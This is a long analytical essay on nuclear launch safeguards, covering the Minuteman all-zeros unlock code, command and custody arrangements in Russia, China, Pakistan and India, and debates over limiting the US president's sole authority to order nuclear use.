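Much of the online coverage follows Today I Found Out's *For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos*. Gizmodo carried some of the same passages, as did Outside the Beltway's *When The Nuclear Launch Code Was 00000000*, so the number of retellings does not strengthen the evidence.

The zeros were not a launch code, because launching takes a separate command with its own code, which Shirriff describes as different for every pairing of launch center and missile. IFLScience's *Your Password May Be Stronger Than US Nuclear Codes* compares the zeros to a phone PIN of 0000, but a PIN alone opens a phone. Someone who knew the zeros would still have needed access to a capsule and its launch keys, and other crews could have inhibited the launch.

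The lock was not a PAL, although Blair's column called it one. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, pointed out that it controlled the missile, so a thief who detached the warhead would have left the lock behind. The zeros did not surprise him, because he knew how much the Pentagon feared that a lock would block a proper order. But he went too far in claiming that PALs had nothing to do with American launch officers, since Wiesner's aims for the locks in Europe included stopping unauthorized use by American troops.

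Kennedy's Memorandum 160 did not cover missiles in American silos, so SAC did not breach it. McNamara may have given SAC separate instructions about Minuteman, but Blair quotes none. SAC may have disobeyed an order, or it may have installed exactly what McNamara asked for and used it in a way that defeated his purpose.

"Nearly two decades" is also too long. The original launch centers had no digits to set. In *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description*, Cannon (2018), a retired Air Force chief master sergeant, recalls a panel with ten toggle switches, one for each missile. A steady tone over a cable kept each missile safe, and crews began a launch by switching the tone off. Cannon dates the panel's replacement to a modification program that began around 1968, so the zeros could have lasted about ten years at most in those launch centers. Earlier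 crews faced even less of a barrier, since they had no code to enter. Gizmodo's figure of 50 missiles is wrong too, because 50 is a single squadron and the force had grown to 1,000.

### A code in place of an officer

In Minuteman's early years, both officers in the capsule had to stay awake, so each site needed two crews. The crews alternated 12-hour shifts underground, usually for three days. According to Nuclear Companion, Rivet Save eliminated the second crew, shortened tours from 36 to 24 hours and cut the number of crew members by a third.

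In 1977 a technical lock replaced part of a human check. While one officer slept, the other could do things that a colleague might once have noticed, such as tampering with equipment or letting someone in, but could no longer enable a missile. The lock protected against a conspiracy better than the rule it partly replaced. Previously, four officers in two launch centers could launch missiles unless colleagues elsewhere stopped them in time. After the change, not even all ten officers on duty in a squadron could enable a missile without a code from outside.

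The lock also shifted trust to whoever held the codes. Blair wrote on Arms Control Wonk that the military holds all the codes for unlocking missiles and disperses them widely among its commanders, so that an attack on headquarters can't block a launch. The new panel therefore restrained launch crews but did little to restrain a commander who could send them a valid code.

Blair's 2004 column implies a different reason for the change. He had pressed the Air Force about the locks since leaving it in 1974, and in 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article warning that terrorists might seize a launch center. Right after mentioning the article, Blair writes that the locks "were activated in 1977", which Bellovin took as a swift official response. The article may have helped, but SAC's history links the new panels to Rivet Save. SAC had launch centers in several states, so it had probably planned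 the work before the article came out. SAC had treated an outside code as a threat to readiness for years, but accepted one when doing so allowed a smaller crew force.

### How a lock can be empty for years

The Minuteman lock was useless against the missile crews because they already had the code. The panel was in place and the missile's decoder worked, so an inspector who checked only the equipment would have found nothing wrong. To find the fault, the inspector would have had to ask whether two officers could enable a missile without a message from outside. McNamara seems to have assumed that installing the locks was enough.

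He learned otherwise 27 years after the practice ended, although the setting appeared in an unclassified manual and thousands of launch officers had seen it. The officers considered it routine, and a civilian official had little reason to read instructions about thumbwheels. Even when Congress asked directly, the service that had run the missiles supplied the answer.

SAC's officers controlled how the lock operated, but they were also responsible for making sure that a launch order worked, and they would take the blame if a missing code kept a missile from firing. Other organizations are now more involved. *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes for the yearly change, which can take up to 20 hours at a launch site. This system would make it much harder to leave a panel at zeros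 for years. But a yearly change would not reveal a copy of the new code kept in the capsule, so somebody from outside the missile force still has to check what the crews can do without an order.

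## Control of nuclear use in Russia, China, Pakistan and India

A government can also store its warheads away from the missile crews, so that even a crew with the launch codes can't fire a nuclear weapon until someone delivers a warhead. The Soviet Union did this at first, and China mostly still does. Analysts think India and Pakistan do too, although new missiles and submarines are making it harder to keep warheads separate.

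In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) express less confidence in their estimates for China than in those for Russia, and still less in those for Pakistan and India. These estimates mostly cover how many weapons exist and where they are, which satellite images help to establish. Satellite images cannot show who must agree to an order to use nuclear weapons, so claims about codes and consent depend on official statements, memoirs and interviews.

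### Three briefcases in Moscow

Analysts believe that three Russians have a Cheget, a briefcase that connects its holder to the nuclear command system. They are President Vladimir Putin, Defense Minister Andrey Belousov, and Valery Gerasimov, who heads the General Staff, which directs military operations. Belousov or Gerasimov must cosign Putin's order before anyone can launch, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

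Requiring the Russian president to get approval from either of two other officials would prevent most improper launches and block few additional proper ones, if the three made errors independently. Suppose each wrongly approves an improper launch 10% of the time, and blocks or misses a proper one 10% of the time. An improper launch would then succeed 1.9% of the time and a proper order would fail 10.9% of the time, compared with 10% for each if the president decided alone. But Putin appointed both officials and can dismiss them, so their errors are unlikely to be independent of his.

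It isn't certain that the rule exists. In *What do Putin’s constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?*, the Federation of American Scientists points out that neither the constitution nor Russian doctrine gives the other two men a say in the decision, and considers it more likely that their briefcases pass the president's order down the chain. Even so, an official whose equipment has to relay an order could block it by refusing. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds no reliable information about who must take part, but thinks the Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone.

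The briefcases don't fire missiles, and according to Podvig, the system is physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leaders would first hold a conference call and use their terminals to send a "preliminary command" connecting the channels that carry launch orders. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of an attack, which Soviet planners expected to come from nuclear explosions on their own territory. The leaders could still decide not to retaliate. The designers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, though nobody could have tested whether they succeeded.

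Russia's military leaders can prevent the president from launching a first strike on his own, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited. The command system can transmit a launch order only after a "missile attack" signal. If no attack is under way, the central command post has to generate that signal by hand, on orders from the president and the defense minister. The chapter relies on a handful of unclassified reports, mostly from the mid-1990s, and the procedure may have changed.

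The generals face a weaker check. The General Staff sends out the codes that release the weapons, and *Strategic Command and Control*, an undated page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the General Staff as able to start a missile attack with or without political permission. According to the 2001 chapter, however, command centers can use their own codes only if they have lost contact with the president, sensors have recorded nuclear explosions in Russia, and the president has given permission in advance. These conditions may stop a lone duty officer, but they would be less of an obstacle to the whole General Staff, which runs the command posts where the equipment is kept.

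### Locks, a sledgehammer and a coup

The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that by 1991 all Soviet long-range weapons, on land and at sea, had electronic locks that needed codes from the leadership. This was stricter than American practice at the time, which still let submarine crews launch without a code from outside. The public evidence on shorter-range weapons is weaker. Podvig notes that early Soviet weapons had no blocking devices and that these came much later, so it is unclear how many older tactical warheads ever got them.

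The Soviet military also worried that security would hinder a launch. In 1980 inspectors asked General Georgy Novikov of the missile forces what he would do if a launch order came and the safe holding the codes would not open. He said he would knock off the lock with a sledgehammer he kept nearby. The inspectors criticized him, but the head of the General Staff said he would be acting correctly, according to a spokesman quoted in Schneier (2012), *Russian Nuclear Launch Code Backup Procedure*. A safe that can be broken open this way does little to stop a general, though it may stop a junior officer who has colleagues in the room.

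In August 1991 a group of hard-liners detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and tried to seize power. The plotters included the defense minister, one of the people normally needed to authorize a launch. Blair, the former Minuteman officer, told the Los Angeles Times that three senior commanders had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it "unsettling" that the crucial obstacle was the opposition of individual military chiefs. The commanders acted as a second keyholder should, but no rule required them to, and others in their posts might have obeyed.

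Lower-ranking officers have also ignored orders that looked wrong. Podvig writes that in the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centers an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. This is encouraging, but an order to raise the alert level is much easier to ignore than an order to launch.

### Perimeter

Perimeter is a backup for sending launch orders if the normal channels fail. Its command post can fire rockets that broadcast the order and the codes to missile silos during 20 to 50 minutes of flight, according to the 2001 chapter. The silo missiles could then launch without any action by their crews.

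Perimeter, the Soviet system known as the Dead Hand, would need somebody in the chain of command to assess the situation, although popular accounts describe a machine that retaliates by itself. How much freedom that person would have is unknown. Soviet officials considered an automatic mode, but Podvig finds that it lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way. Perimeter is therefore closer to predelegation than to an automatic system, except that equipment has to confirm some of the circumstances, while Eisenhower's commanders only had to judge for themselves that his conditions were met. The idea is still in use, since Kristensen and colleagues list a missile regiment at Yurya whose Sirena-M rockets probably carry launch codes instead of warheads.

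Such a backup can make a hasty decision less likely. A president who receives an ambiguous warning can send the preliminary command and wait, knowing that the force could still retaliate if he were killed. Podvig applies this reasoning to the false alarm of September 1983, when an early-warning satellite reported several American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Petrov helped, but Podvig doubts that he saved the world, because even if his superiors had believed the alarm, they would at most have sent the preliminary command.

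Podvig's reading depends on Russia still being willing to wait until enemy warheads land before it fires. The 2001 chapter treated launch on warning, which means firing before they land, as one of the main Soviet options. In his 2025 paper, Podvig argues that the Soviet Union avoided relying on it, partly because its radars gave too little notice. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch against Russia among the conditions for nuclear use. Podvig thinks this condition may be meant to keep enemies uncertain and that the basic procedure probably has not changed. If he is wrong about the procedure, a false alarm is more dangerous in Russia today than it was in 1983.

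### The depot at Asipovichy

Civilian industry kept the first Soviet bombs in storage as components. In 1958 a separate branch of the Defense Ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, took custody of the bombs. Early missiles stood on duty without warheads, and the directorate's staff would have had to bring the warheads out and mount them before a launch. This practice ended for long-range missiles in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union built silos for missiles that could fire quickly. The directorate then mounted the warheads and handed the armed missiles to their crews.

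Russia's silo and submarine missiles are ready to launch within minutes. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 1,794 more warheads for shorter-range forces, and analysts believe it keeps these warheads in central depots. In December 2024 Putin spoke of keeping the shorter-range forces "on constant alert". He may have meant only the launchers, since there has been no sign of warheads mounted on them in normal times.

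Kristensen and colleagues found no conclusive public evidence that Russian nuclear warheads had arrived in Belarus. The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, said in December 2023 that Russia had finished delivering nuclear weapons, and a year later that the country was hosting dozens of warheads. Satellite pictures show a Cold War depot at Asipovichy with a new four-layer fence and housing nearby, probably for the 12th Main Directorate. But in March 2026 workers were still building the rail line and loading platform inside the depot, and Russia would most likely move warheads by rail.

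If warheads do come to Belarus, Russian custodians would presumably guard them while Belarusian troops operated some of the launchers. American custody of the bombs on allied aircraft gave little control in 1960, but in Belarus distance would help prevent unauthorized use. Belarusian Su-25 pilots would probably have to fly to a Russian depot in Russia to collect their bombs. The base for Belarus's Iskander missiles, however, is only about seven miles from the depot in Belarus.

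### Warheads in the Qinling mountains

In China, the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, gives the order to use nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping chairs it. In a report to a treaty conference in April 2026, the Chinese government described its nuclear command as "highly centralized" and promised the "strictest and most accurate execution" of the commission's orders. The government has not published how many members must agree or whether Xi could decide alone.

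Analysts describe six stages between daily routine and a launch. Missile bases first speed up their preparations and tighten security, then go to maximum readiness. At the fourth stage, designated base commanders gain the authority to launch, but only when a formal order arrives. A preparatory order with precise timing follows, and then the formal order from the commission. A system with this many steps suits a country that expects a crisis to build over days or weeks.

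China's main brake on nuclear use has been to store warheads apart from their launchers. Nearly all of its roughly 620 warheads are probably kept this way, in regional depots and a central complex under the Qinling mountains. Special units at each missile base look after the warheads, and other units may ship them to the brigades by road or rail. A rogue brigade would therefore need help from people outside it to get warheads. Very little public information exists on whether Chinese warheads also have coded locks.

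Chinese missile submarines may already be an exception. Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that the submarines carry warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed it.

### What launch on warning would change

The Pentagon believes that China is moving toward launch on warning, which Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike". It cites about 320 new silos for quick-firing missiles, a growing number of warning satellites and exercises in which crews practice launching before impact. In December 2024 China fired several long-range missiles in quick succession, apparently from silos, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. In a 2021 drill, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the battalion's commander ordered an immediate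 launch. The battalion may not have had a nuclear role.

China cannot launch on warning while its warheads are stored away from its missiles. An American missile would arrive in roughly half an hour, too little time to fetch a warhead from the mountains, mount it and fire. China could still keep warheads in storage normally, and mount them and adopt launch on warning only as a crisis grew. Kristensen and colleagues think this would be enough, because a nuclear attack on China would probably follow a period of rising tension. Some Chinese launchers would also survive an attack in tunnels scattered across the mountains, so China could retaliate even if it did not launch on warning.

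*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from an American research center at the Livermore weapons laboratory, cautions that the worst-case predictions are possible but not necessarily the most likely. The Pentagon's 2025 report said China had probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles, but commercial satellite pictures have not shown widespread loading. A missile in a silo also need not have a warhead. Kristensen and colleagues can reach the Pentagon's total of more than 600 Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos. Even if those warheads exist, they may be in storage.

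At China's three new silo fields, the brigade's own personnel probably mount the warheads on site, whereas most other brigades rely on the base that commands them. Underground facilities under construction at the fields could store warheads. If China uses them that way, the people who can fire a missile and the people who can arm it will belong to the same unit, even before any warheads are mounted in peacetime.

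In July 2023 Xi Jinping removed the two top officers of China's Rocket Force, which runs the land-based missiles, and replaced them with men from the navy and air force. American intelligence had found corruption so serious that some silo lids would not have opened properly. Kristensen and colleagues think the recent purges make it unlikely that Xi would hand warheads to the military in normal times. That seems right, because a leader who doubts his officers has good reason to keep warheads away from them. But the investigations probably also led to repairs that made the silos more usable, and officers who have watched their superiors disappear may be slower to question an order.

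### Pakistan's army chief

Pakistan's National Command Authority, a council of ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister, decides on nuclear use. The Strategic Plans Division is its secretariat and manages the weapons. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who once worked in the division, describes it and the joint military headquarters as the authority "de jure and de facto" on nuclear matters, acting on the prime minister's behalf. It is less clear how many council members must agree in a crisis.

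In November 2025, the 27th Amendment to Pakistan's constitution changed the military half of this system. It abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, also chief of the defense forces, and created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) requires the new commander to be an army general. The prime minister appoints him on the army chief's recommendation, and no court may question the choice.

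General Aamer Raza became the first commander in July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM appoints Gen Aamer as CNSC* (2026). The Quint reported that his command brings together the strategic forces of the army, navy and air force. The navy and air force had always put their own officers in charge of their strategic forces.

For almost nine months, Pakistan's law on the National Command Authority gave a role to a chairman whose office no longer existed. On August 20, 2026, both houses of parliament passed a bill to fix this, according to The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026). The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces the chairman with the army chief throughout the law, backdated to November 2025. It also adds the strategic commander to the council and removes one other seat, probably the army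 chief's old one, since he would otherwise have been listed twice.

Defenders of the change see it as little more than an administrative adjustment. An article in Asia Times argues that the prime minister still chairs the council, that no single office can act alone and that "multiple procedural locks must align" before anyone can act, but it doesn't describe the locks. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) gives a more worrying assessment, predicting that Munir will have full command over the Strategic Plans Division.

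Asia Times is probably right on the legal question, since nothing in the new laws openly moves the decision to a soldier. But the value of having several keyholders depends on how freely each can refuse. The strategic commander is appointed on the army chief's recommendation. Abbasi reports in *Pakistan parliament approves bill reshaping military command structure* that the Defence Forces Act, passed on the same day, also lets the chief of defense forces dismiss or discipline military personnel. Munir may therefore be able to end the career of an officer who objects to him.

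The prime minister may also be able to hand the army chief the whole decision on nuclear use. *Pakistani President Pushed Away from NCA's Chairmanship* (2010), an article on a defense blog, described the original law as letting the prime minister delegate all the council's powers to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. If this is accurate and the clause is still in force, the 2026 bill lets him delegate them to the army chief instead. A blog is weak evidence for what a law says, so this needs checking against the text of the 2010 act.

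### Pakistan's locks and short-range missiles

Pakistani officials have said for about two decades that two people, and in some cases three, must act together to handle or use a nuclear weapon. They also say the weapons have coded locks of Pakistani design. No outsider has been able to verify either claim. The officials have an interest in reassuring foreigners who worry about theft by militants, but also in making the claims true, because the same militants have attacked Pakistani bases.

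Most analysts think Pakistan keeps its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. The Nasr, a missile with a range of roughly 70 kilometers, makes this separation harder to maintain. Pakistan built it to threaten Indian tank columns that had crossed the border, so it would have to be close to the fighting and ready early. If the warheads stayed in a depot, the tanks might overrun the launchers before the warheads arrived. If the warheads were moved forward, only the locks, the codes and the officers present would restrain their use. Pakistan says it keeps central control of all its weapons. That is possible with good locks and communications, but communications are most likely to fail on a battlefield.

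### India's divided custody

India published the outline of its nuclear command system in January 2003. Only a Political Council under the prime minister can authorize nuclear use. An Executive Council under the national security adviser advises it and carries out its decisions. The government also said it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation, but did not say who was in them. It has not published a voting rule, so it is unclear whether the other ministers can veto a decision or only take part in the discussion.

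For years India's strongest brake was that no single organization had a complete weapon. By most accounts, the civilian atomic energy department held the nuclear cores, defense scientists held the rest of the warhead, and the armed forces held the missiles and aircraft. Assembling a usable weapon required people from all three. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it could accept the delay more easily than Pakistan.

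Two newer kinds of weapon don't fit this arrangement. The first is the canistered missile, such as the Agni-V, which is sealed in a protective tube so that crews can move and fire it quickly. Opening the tube to add a warhead would lose much of that benefit, so many analysts suspect that India will store at least some of these missiles with warheads attached. In September 2025 India also fired a canistered Agni-Prime from a railway launcher, and officials praised its short reaction time. Neither the design nor the test proves that any canistered missile carries a warhead today.

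India's missile submarine INS Arihant completed what the government called its first deterrence patrol in 2018. A submarine can't return to port for its warheads after an attack, so they must be aboard for the patrol to work as a deterrent. Civilian scientists can no longer withhold a warhead component once the submarine is at sea, so India has to rely on codes, the crew or both. It has published almost nothing about either.

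### The missile that flew to Mian Channu

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew more than 100 kilometers past the border and came down near the town of Mian Channu, where it damaged property but killed nobody. According to Pakistan, the missile was a conventional weapon and carried no warhead. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later.

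The Indian government first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August 2022, after an inquiry, the air force said that officers had departed from standard procedures, and it dismissed three of them. One of the three challenged his dismissal in court. According to Indian press reports of the case, the air force said that the missiles' combat connectors, which link them to the launcher's firing circuits, should have been disconnected, and that members of the crew knew they were still connected but failed to stop the launcher's commander. The dismissed officer disputed his share of the blame, saying he had been trained in maintenance, not operations.

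If the air force's account is right, the safeguard was a gap of a few centimeters between a plug and a socket, and it depended on somebody remembering to disconnect them. In India, more than one person was present and some knew about the danger, but nobody intervened. That is arguably worse than what happened at Minot, where the crews overlooked the warheads because they believed the missiles were harmless.

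The accident is weaker evidence about India's nuclear weapons, which a different command controls under tighter rules, but it does show what each brake would have done if the missile had been nuclear. If the warhead had been in civilian custody, the missile would have landed without it, while if a locked warhead had been mounted, the lock would have prevented a nuclear explosion but the warhead would have ended up in a Pakistani field. In either case, Pakistan's radar crews could not have told what the missile was carrying during its few minutes of flight.

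### Distance, codes and people

Britain's submarines carry warheads already mounted on missiles and need no code from shore to launch them, so the main safeguard against unauthorised use is that several people on board must cooperate. British aircraft bombs once had little more protection, and Schneier notes that they used to be secured with bicycle locks. An enemy can't disarm a British submarine by destroying London, but Britain must trust every crew it sends to sea.

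The four other states differ more in what they reveal than the table can show, and most of its entries are informed guesses.

| Country | Who orders use | Who else must agree | Coded locks | Warheads apart in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President | Probably the defense minister or chief of the General Staff | Reported on all long-range weapons | Shorter-range weapons only |
| China | Central Military Commission | Not public | Little known | Nearly all |
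| Pakistan | Council under the prime minister | Not public | Officials say yes | Probably most |
| India | Council under the prime minister | Not public | Little known | Probably most, except at sea |

Keeping warheads apart from their delivery systems reduces readiness the most. Moving and mounting them may take hours, and trucks and trains are easier to attack or rob than a silo. An enemy who sees the convoys may also conclude that an attack is coming. But separation slows down everyone, including the head of government, which locks and two-person rules can't do. In January 1978 a Soviet radar commander who was showing his equipment to a party official ran it in training mode without telling his superiors. A simulated Chinese attack went up the chain as a real alarm, and the army's command center called it off only seven minutes before the supposed impact. A leader whose warheads were in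 a depot could not have acted on that alarm in time, even if he had fully believed it.

Sending the unlocking code with the order to use a weapon reduces readiness very little, but it doesn't restrain whoever holds the codes, which in Russia may mean the General Staff.

Relying on people reduces readiness only slightly if spare staff are available, and people can make judgments that locks can't, such as whether the man giving the order is a plotter. The Soviet commanders made that judgment in 1991, and the Indian crew in 2022 apparently failed at a much simpler task. People are also the easiest brake for a leader to remove, since he only has to replace them.

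Another weakness of separation is that governments plan to end it in a crisis. From then on, safety depends on whatever codes and trained crews the country already has. China, India and Pakistan have had less need to develop these than countries that have kept armed missiles on alert for decades. The three countries would first rely on these safeguards when leaders were frightened and false alarms were most believable.

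## The order itself: one president or several officials

Launch crews work in pairs so that each person can stop the other, but the president can order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. This power, called sole authority, began as a brake on the generals. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the armed forces planned to have another atomic bomb ready by about August 19. As Kos and Gibbons recount in *A Sobering Duty* (2025), President Truman learned of the plan and told military leaders not to use another bomb without his explicit approval. The National Security Council adopted the principle in 1948, leaving the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required", according to Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*.

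Later safeguards served the same purpose. Two launch officers can check an order against the sealed codes in their safe, but there is no higher order against which to check the president's decision. Cold War planners also wanted a fast reply to a surprise attack, and they assumed "sane leadership at the top", as Blair, the former launch officer, put it in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. In 1962 President Kennedy told a visiting Danish minister that there was no logical reason for the decision to be his, and that history had given him the power.

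### After the president speaks

The political scientist Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. In the first, warning systems have reported an attack and a conference is already under way. In the second, the president has to contact a command center, normally the Pentagon's, and the officers there have time to ask why.

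General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked his own operations center why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. He would then have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. If not, he expected officers to tell the president that they needed more information, and to bring in senior advisers.

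The president does not have to answer these questions or take the advice. The aide who carries the football has no vote. Military lawyers review the prepared strike options in advance, so an order to carry out one of them could look lawful even if the president had a terrible reason for choosing it.

The head of Strategic Command may not get a chance to object. In *Loose Cannons* (2020), Blair describes an order that goes from the president to the Pentagon war room and then directly to the commanders of the submarines, bombers and missiles. The last person able to question it might be the officer in charge of the war room that day.

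That officer would have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 20* says officers may disregard only orders that are unambiguously illegal. Few orders in a large war would be that clearly illegal. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it demonstrably saved 170 million Americans. He was not very worried about a president who went mad in peacetime, but he thought there was much less protection against one who was "erratic in a war".

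The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) held a hearing on the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, the first by a congressional foreign affairs committee in 41 years. Kehler testified that if he doubted an order's legality, he would say he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he didn't know.

Senior officials have sometimes tried to add a check of their own. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to consult him or the secretary of state before carrying out a nuclear order from President Nixon, although historians dispute the story. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, General Milley asked officers to call him about any nuclear order. Neither man had the legal power to block an order, and officers who waited for his agreement might have been disobeying the president.

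### What the defense secretary confirms

Many people wrongly believe that the secretary of defense must agree to a launch. The belief resurfaced in early 2024, when Lloyd Austin, then the secretary, went into the hospital without promptly telling the White House. Elected representatives who commented on the episode misunderstood the chain of command, according to The Lawfare Podcast's *Chatter*.

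The secretary approves war plans in advance and would normally advise the president, but has no vote on the order. *The President's Weapon*, an Atlantic article reprinted by Reader Supported News, reports that after the president reads out the code from the biscuit, another official in the room, probably the secretary, must affirm that the person who used it really is the president. Other accounts give the secretary no formal part in this step. If the Atlantic's account is right, the secretary could delay an order by refusing to identify the president, but would have to lie or disobey to do so.

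Authentication by a second official therefore protects against an impostor with a stolen card, but not against a real president who gives the order for a bad reason. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that many nuclear states abroad do give a defense minister or military chief an important role, which may explain part of the confusion.

### Second keys for first use

Most proposals for a second key apply only to first use, meaning a nuclear strike that does not answer a nuclear attack, because such a strike can usually wait. The law is also clearer for retaliation. A legal paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) finds little question that the president may respond to a nuclear attack without prior authorization.

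In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) propose that the secretary of defense certify that a nuclear launch order is valid, meaning that it came from the president, and that the attorney general certify that it is legal. Either could name a designee. Neither would certify that the strike was wise, although an official who thought it was madness could withhold certification. Betts and Waxman would prefer the executive branch to adopt the procedure itself, but think Congress could impose it.

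Representative Scott Peters put a weaker version into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025). The secretary of defense alone would certify to five congressional leaders, at most seven days before the strike, that the decision was valid and legal. The leaders could not stop the strike, and the certificate could reach them a minute before launch. The bill exempts declared wars, retaliation and any period in which sensors have detected a missile heading for the United States or certain allies. The missile need not be nuclear, so one conventional Iranian missile heading for Turkey, a NATO member, would lift the requirement.

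Another proposal would require the president, the vice president and the speaker of the House to agree to the order, according to the Arms Control Association. The president can't dismiss either of the other two, and the speaker often belongs to the opposing party. But the speaker is a legislator, and courts have been wary of letting members of Congress carry out executive decisions.

The strictest proposal is the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in the U.S. Senate as S. 192 and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the House as H.R. 669. It would forbid federal spending on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. This would make an order without that authorization illegal, giving officers a much clearer reason to refuse it, but it would not physically stop a launch because the missiles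 are already paid for.

Under the bill, a strike counts as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally has taken place. The 2017 version, described by Mulligan (2017) in *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, left that finding to the president, who could have escaped the restriction by asserting that an enemy had launched. The new wording closes that loophole, but it also makes retaliation depend on both officials. If an attack on Washington killed either of them and nobody had taken over the post, retaliation for a real nuclear strike could count as illegal first use.

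| Proposal | Needed before first use | If sensors show an incoming missile |
|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Certificates from the defense secretary and attorney general | Probably exempt |
| Peters bill | Certificate from the defense secretary | Exempt |
| Markey and Lieu bill | Declared war and express authorization by Congress | No exemption |

None of these would cover a conventional or cyber attack, for instance on a foreign data center.

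### Who may limit the commander in chief

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and presidents of both parties have read this as giving them control over how the armed forces fight. On this view, Congress may decide whether the country goes to war, but choosing a weapon during a war is a battlefield decision for the president. A veto for cabinet members would also let unelected officials overrule an elected president. Knight-Boyle considers such a veto both constitutionally and democratically problematic.

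But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to declare war, make rules for the armed forces and control spending. Some of the president's nuclear authority comes from statute, which Congress can amend. Brookings cites a law that lets the president direct civilian agencies to deliver weapons to the military for such use as he "deems necessary in the interest of national defense".

Courts would probably start from a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Under its test, as Mulligan explains, a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against a law. He can then prevail only if the Constitution gives him that power exclusively. Mulligan found perhaps one Supreme Court decision that let a president defy Congress this way in foreign relations, a 2015 case about recognizing foreign territory, not war. The president's claim is strongest when repelling an attack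 and seems weakest when starting a nuclear war in peacetime. Using nuclear weapons first in an existing war falls somewhere in between. Courts often refuse to hear disputes over war powers, so they may never clearly answer the question.

Certificates are easier to defend than a requirement for Congress to approve each strike, because the officials confirm that an order is authentic and lawful and leave the choice of weapon to the president. This argument is somewhat weaker if everyone understands that the officials may refuse because they disagree with the order.

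### Delay, dismissal and allies

Whitlark's *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (2019) gives the best case for leaving the president's authority unchanged. One person can act faster and more secretly than 535 members of Congress. An enemy that expects American officials to argue during a crisis may take more risks. Allies who rely on American protection may also doubt it and build nuclear weapons of their own.

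This objection is strong against the Markey and Lieu bill. Congress has not declared war since the Second World War, so requiring a declaration would come close to banning first use, which NATO's strategy has always kept as an option. The objection is much weaker against the Betts and Waxman plan, because that plan lets the president use nuclear weapons first if two officials, or their designees, sign, and an enemy could not count on either refusing.

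Delay is still a concern even if retaliation is exempt, because somebody must decide whether an attack is under way. Knight-Boyle points out that officials might argue over this at the worst moment. The hardest case is a strike like the one LeMay described, against an enemy who seems about to attack. The United States can wait longer than a country whose whole force might be destroyed, because it has submarines that would survive an attack and could retaliate. A coded lock at the top would also be difficult to build, because it could not distinguish first use from retaliation. The president would need a way around the lock, which would also work for an improper order.

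The more serious weakness of the cabinet proposals is that a president can dismiss officials who refuse. In October 1973, Nixon wanted to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy refused and lost their jobs, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor that same evening. If each official had an independent 10% chance of approving an improper strike, a president who could go through five of them would have about a 41% chance of finding one who approved.

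The refusals would still delay the order and alert other officials. The vice president and cabinet might use the delay to remove the president's powers under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, although nobody has used that procedure against a president's will. A law could also bar anyone appointed during the crisis from signing, but none of these proposals includes such a rule.

Some reformers would settle for consultation. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* recommends that every prepared nuclear option pass a legal review by several departments before any crisis. Whitlark also favors earlier discussion with Congress and better training for presidents. These measures would cause little delay, but a determined president could ignore them.

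### The Iran war

The debate over sole authority revived within weeks after the United States began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. In Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith argued that only Trump's own judgment would keep him from ordering a nuclear strike. He doubted that government lawyers would object, because they had already accepted the White House's version of events when they approved attacks on boats allegedly carrying drugs.

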